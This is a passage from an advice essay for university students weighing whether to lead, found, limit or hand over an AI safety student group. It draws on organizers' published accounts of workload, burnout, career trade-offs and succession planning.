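An author writing for AI safety groups in early 2025 gave similar advice. He or she told organizers not to give up full-time research to do more organizing, and to run activities that would help their research, such as a reading group on papers they wanted to read anyway. The author suggested that people who weren't yet doing research consider whether they could do impactful work within two or three years, and use the group to prepare if so. The author expected AI to make human safety researchers largely obsolete before long, leaving new recruits little time to contribute. Those forecasts are now almost two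 years old, but the advice doesn't depend entirely on them, because a student with a good research position has a lot to lose by leaving it even if the field will need people for decades.

The author also claimed that organizers have often had the most impactful careers to come out of AI safety groups, but gave no figures. If that is true, organizers who neglect their own training may also reduce the good their group does. The advice favored graduate students over undergraduates, but one commenter replied that people with little experience had often produced some of the best work. Research may therefore be a realistic alternative for some undergraduates too.

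Student organizers often lack support that people in a regular job have, and *Student group organising is hard and important* lists a manager, operational support and people to ask for advice among the things they miss. They may have at most a year to learn before they are responsible for the group's whole strategy. That can teach them to make decisions quickly, but they may have nobody to tell them when a decision was bad.

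One commenter on the EA Oxford organizer's case for full-time organizing suspected that most people would learn more, and faster, in a specialized role at an established organization. The commenter had never run a university group, but felt they had learned far less running an organization that searched for talent than in their earlier work as a researcher. This is one person's experience of a different job, though it fits 80,000 Hours' warning about the lack of training in field-building.

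A student who wants a career in field-building may also need some direct work. *There is no separate community building track* proposes that community builders spend about 20% of their time on it. Zabel, who funded such work at Open Philanthropy, thought she spent closer to 5 to 10% of her time keeping up with the subject, but said that studying the main problems in depth early in her role had been very useful. A commenter from 80,000 Hours preferred people to do a few years of direct work before specializing in community building. These views concern professionals, who can return to learning between projects more easily than a student can repeat a semester.

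## Choosing, limiting and leaving the role

Students sometimes take over a group because nobody else will. It makes more sense for them to start with the career they want and consider the role last.

### Making the decision

A student deciding whether to lead a group can start by identifying the career they want and what they most lack for it. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, reports in *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* that employers want people who can lead work without much supervision. It found that hiring managers looked for a strong track record, either years of professional experience or a few impressive projects. A student who wants to do research probably lacks finished research, and one who wants to work in policy probably lacks government experience. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* adds that some government jobs require citizenship, a security clearance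 or a particular degree. A student group can't supply any of these. Organizing helps more if the student has never run anything or knows nobody in the field.

The role should also be compared with the best realistic alternative for the same hours. A plan to apply somewhere is worth less than an offer the student already has, and how much less depends on the chance of getting in. Many technical research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Kairos received 6,000 applications for a recent round of SPAR, its research training program, and expected to accept well over 500 people, or more than one in twelve. A commenter on *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* thought that even impressive first-years had a fairly low chance of getting into SPAR without research experience.

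The student should then find out whether the campus already has a group, even an inactive one. In August 2026, two incoming second-year students were restarting the University of Pennsylvania's group, which had been active until late 2024. Hazem and galchen2 (2026) wrote in *Help (re)start AI Safety at UPenn!* that they were still regaining access to the old group's email, Slack and data. They also mentioned a university center that had run its own AI safety reading group that summer. A student who mainly wants to read papers with others may only need to join a group like that.

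If a group exists, leading one program for a term is usually the safest way to start. The job is small and ends on a known date, and the student finds out whether they like the work. Directing the group makes more sense for someone who has already led a program and wants practice in managing people. Founding a group suits students who have none to join, and it is better done with a co-founder.

Before accepting the role, the student should set a weekly limit and an end date, and tell the other organizers both. A former leader of Oxford's AI safety group recommends making a reasonable estimate of how long the work will take and multiplying it by two or three. By that rule, a student with a limit of eight hours a week should take on only three or four hours of estimated work. The end date can be the last week of term, so the student has to decide then whether to continue.

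### What founding costs

Chin and Rodskog (2026) explain in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* that founding a group takes courage as well as time. The founder has to speak in public, become known on campus as "the AI safety person" and trust their own knowledge enough to lead, usually alone. The students best suited to this are often busy with other ambitious goals.

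Chin and Rodskog lead the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which helps founders look for colleagues, build a website, plan their strategy and apply to Pathfinder. For particularly promising groups, they are prepared to do more during the fall, such as giving strategic advice or taking on some of the organizing, either themselves or through volunteers from other groups. A founder should ask how many hours these helpers will work, on which tasks and until when, because the founder will have to take over their work when they leave.

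The initiative also has a stake in the student's answer, because it exists to recruit founders and Kairos wants more groups at top universities. It uses its 20-minute introductory call to assess whether the student would be good for a group, so the student still has to work out separately whether they would benefit from the role.

### Two invented cases

A hypothetical first-year computer science student has read about AI risk but knows nobody who works on it. She thinks she wants to do research, and she most needs contacts and a first project. SPAR has rejected her and no professor has offered her a place in a lab, so without the group she would probably spend her time on other clubs.

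She has finished the introductory course run by her university's AI safety group, and the director asks her to become vice president. She offers instead to lead one section of the course in the spring, for at most five hours a week, and to stop after the last session. She also asks the graduate students in the group whether any of them needs help with a project, which is realistic at some universities. The commenter on SPAR thought that giving very junior students their first research experience was one of the most valuable things the University of Chicago's group did, and that it could save those students about a year. If a lab offers her a place in April, she should take it instead of leading another section.

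A hypothetical master's student in machine learning has been offered a three-month research fellowship with a supervisor and a stipend. The director of his university's AI safety group is about to graduate and asks him to take over. He wants to be a researcher, and he most needs a finished paper and a reference from someone who has supervised him. The fellowship could give him both, but running the group probably wouldn't give him either.

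He should accept the fellowship. If he turned it down and applied next year to five programs that each accept 3% of applicants, he would have about a 14% chance of getting into at least one, assuming their decisions are independent. His real chance would be higher, because one program has already chosen him, but he would be giving up a certain place. If the group closed without him, its members would lose something, but keeping it open wouldn't get him a paper. He could still run an occasional reading group on papers he needs for the project. The decision would be harder if he wanted to manage research programs, or if the fellowship's supervisor had little time for him.

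### Learning from the role and sharing the work

Organizers can choose activities they would want to attend anyway. Besides reading groups on papers the organizer needs to read, Lucy and Josh recommend co-working sessions where members work on their own projects or on applications to programs like MATS. An organizer with an application to write can host a session and write it there.

Being an organizer also gives students a reason to contact people. Meetings with professors led to several research projects for Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative, including a collaboration with Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Bella, who wrote *Student group organising is hard and important*, says 80,000 Hours approached her about a job only because its staff had met her at an event she attended as an organizer. She also found what she had learned about EA's audience and messaging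 useful in that job.

An organizer who does everything will have little time for any of this. At UBC, Lucy could leave for the Pivotal Fellowship in the middle of the year because other people were ready to take over. The team had already limited its weekly leadership meeting to the people who needed to be there, and most of the new program leads were organized enough to work without much oversight. The timing probably helped too, since the group ran only two sections of its introductory course that semester, down from four in the fall.

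Georgia Tech's group tries to avoid giving logistical work to the people who know the field best. Newer organizers handle tasks such as course applications while they learn about the field from an experienced partner.

This arrangement suits the director and a newcomer who wants to work in operations. A newcomer who wants to do research might end up spending the year on spreadsheets, so they should agree at the start when they will move to a course or reading group.

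### A difficult year at Oxford

The former Oxford leader has written about what went wrong during their year in charge. The group, a team within the university's larger AI society, ran weekly talks with free food afterwards, reading groups, and small research projects that took members about five hours a week for eight weeks.

The leader was already busy and stressed, and took the role because it felt as if no one else would. They kept most of the previous year's plan, assuming that smarter people had already worked out what to do. They also wanted the group to appeal to philosophers, social scientists, economists, engineers and theoretical computer scientists. The work took far more time than they had expected, and they kept underestimating it even after they began tracking their hours. The group did many things adequately rather than a few well, and the leader felt overstretched and incompetent.

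The work didn't suit them either. They enjoyed reading groups, co-working and research sprints, but found talks, logistics and general introductory socials stressful. Most of the keenest members would have been happy with socials and no talks. The leader was slow to cut the talks, partly because the team had already put so much effort into them and partly because they had never decided what result would make them stop.

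Other members were glad to run projects they cared about, and the leader credits them with the group's biggest successes. But nobody was keen to put up posters, set up rooms, manage attendance lists or write to the university. The leader hesitated to give unpleasant tasks to fellow students and often ended up doing them. After about a month the leader no longer felt especially excited about the group, but carried on out of obligation and found this very hard to discuss with the others.

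Successors were scarce because the group had aimed to recruit technical students interested in research, who thought research was cooler and higher-status than community building. For the same reason, the leader, who admits to being bad at organizing, had been among the best candidates for the role. The handover to the next leader went very well, which the outgoing leader attributes to luck.

This is one leader's account, and they say colleagues might disagree with it completely. The leader now thinks they should have limited the group to what its organizers wanted to run, asked Oxford's EA group for help, and started looking for a successor on the first day.

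### What to check after one term

Organizers of EA groups have described similar strain. In *Things EA group organisers need to hear*, Kenneth writes that he helped lead the EA group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and ran its animal advocacy offshoot while taking five classes. When few people came, he added events and paperwork and blamed himself. He felt depressed for weeks or even months before he resigned, and he wishes he had started to step back earlier. He thinks organizing did little for his career except show other people in EA that he was committed.

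A student at Berkeley became president of the EA group at 1 a.m., with no warning. By the end of that day she had given up positions at a research journal and in a lab that would have strengthened her graduate school applications. She still believes she made the right choice, but she had little time to compare the options.

These stories show how long an organizer can struggle before anything changes, but not how common the problem is, because people who had a bad time have more reason to write about it. A manager might notice sooner, but student organizers rarely have one. A commenter on Bella's post described a board member of a city group who offered its organizer a call every few weeks. The organizer answered, "Yes please!" A Pathfinder mentor, a professor or the previous director could offer a student organizer similar calls.

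The organizer can check for these signs at the end of the first term. The thresholds are rules of thumb, best written down before the term starts.

| Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The organizer went over the weekly limit in more than half of the weeks | Narrow the program by cutting the activity that takes the most work for the least result |
| An event keeps missing its attendance target | Narrow the program by dropping the event |
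| One person still does most of the posters, room bookings and emails | Hand over tasks: list the recurring ones and divide them among the team |
| Nobody more experienced has discussed the organizer's work with them in the past month | Find a mentor and agree on regular calls |
| The organizer has learned nothing useful for the career they named | Replace an event with a reading group or co-working session, and stop if the next term is no better |
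| The organizer stays only because nobody else will do it | Set a final date and tell the group |
| The organizer has dropped research or fallen behind in class to keep the group going | Stop, or lead only one program |
| The organizer has felt low or dreaded the work for several weeks | Stop now, and talk to a doctor or the university's counseling service |

Narrowing the program is often good for the group as well. *AI Safety University Organizing* reports strong agreement among organizers from 13 groups that running a few programs very well is better than running more with less support. Stopping may do less damage than the organizer fears. Kenneth made a reliable colleague president of the animal advocacy group and gave the newsletter to someone he had been training. Both groups got through the semester almost unharmed.

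### Finding a successor

Antonio, in *What university groups may be doing wrong in leadership succession*, advises leaders to start planning their succession 12 to 18 months before they leave, hand over responsibilities gradually, and be only advisers by their last term. Antonio researched the question for the Centre for Effective Altruism by talking to organizers and mentors, and has moderate confidence in the advice. According to *Student groups should prioritize succession planning*, the main organizer of Yale's EA group traditionally becomes an adviser for their final year.

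A final-year student or someone on a one-year master's course can't follow that timetable. They should find a younger co-leader before agreeing to run the group, or lead a single program instead.

Group leaders can easily mistake a good volunteer for a successor. Turker, who founded a vegan club and an EA group at university, describes doing this in *10 mistakes I made during our uni group succession*. The vegan club had about ten motivated volunteers, but none was right for the top job. Turker kept encouraging one responsible volunteer without telling her she was meant to take over, and she eventually left. A friend of a friend who had not been active in the club took over instead. Turker still called meetings and drafted plans after that, so other people continued to see Turker as the leader. The later handover of the EA group went much more smoothly.

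A departing leader should therefore ask candidates directly whether they want the job, and stop doing the job once someone has accepted it. They should also pass on the passwords, accounts and written instructions, so that the next leader doesn't have to recover them, as the students at Penn had to. A good handover also helps the departing leader, because an employer can easily check whether the group is still running.

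### What to have on leaving

An organizer who wants to do research or policy work should leave with something they have written. UBC's new leaders plan to add a project to each technical and policy program, such as a blog post or an attempt to reproduce a paper's results. Organizers can do the project alongside the participants. They could also publish a detailed account of what their group tried and how it went, as Lucy and Josh did.

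The organizer should ask for references before leaving, while a mentor or professor who supervised a project still remembers the details. On its support grant form, Kairos also asks applicants whether it may share their data with organizations looking for recommendations. The answer doesn't affect the application, but an organizer who wants a job in the field has good reason to agree.

The organizer should also record results that an outsider can check. One of the UBC founders' goals was to get one to three students "really excited" about AI safety, and they later admitted that their goals were too vague to measure well. Better measures include how many people started and finished a course and how many participants came back to lead a section.
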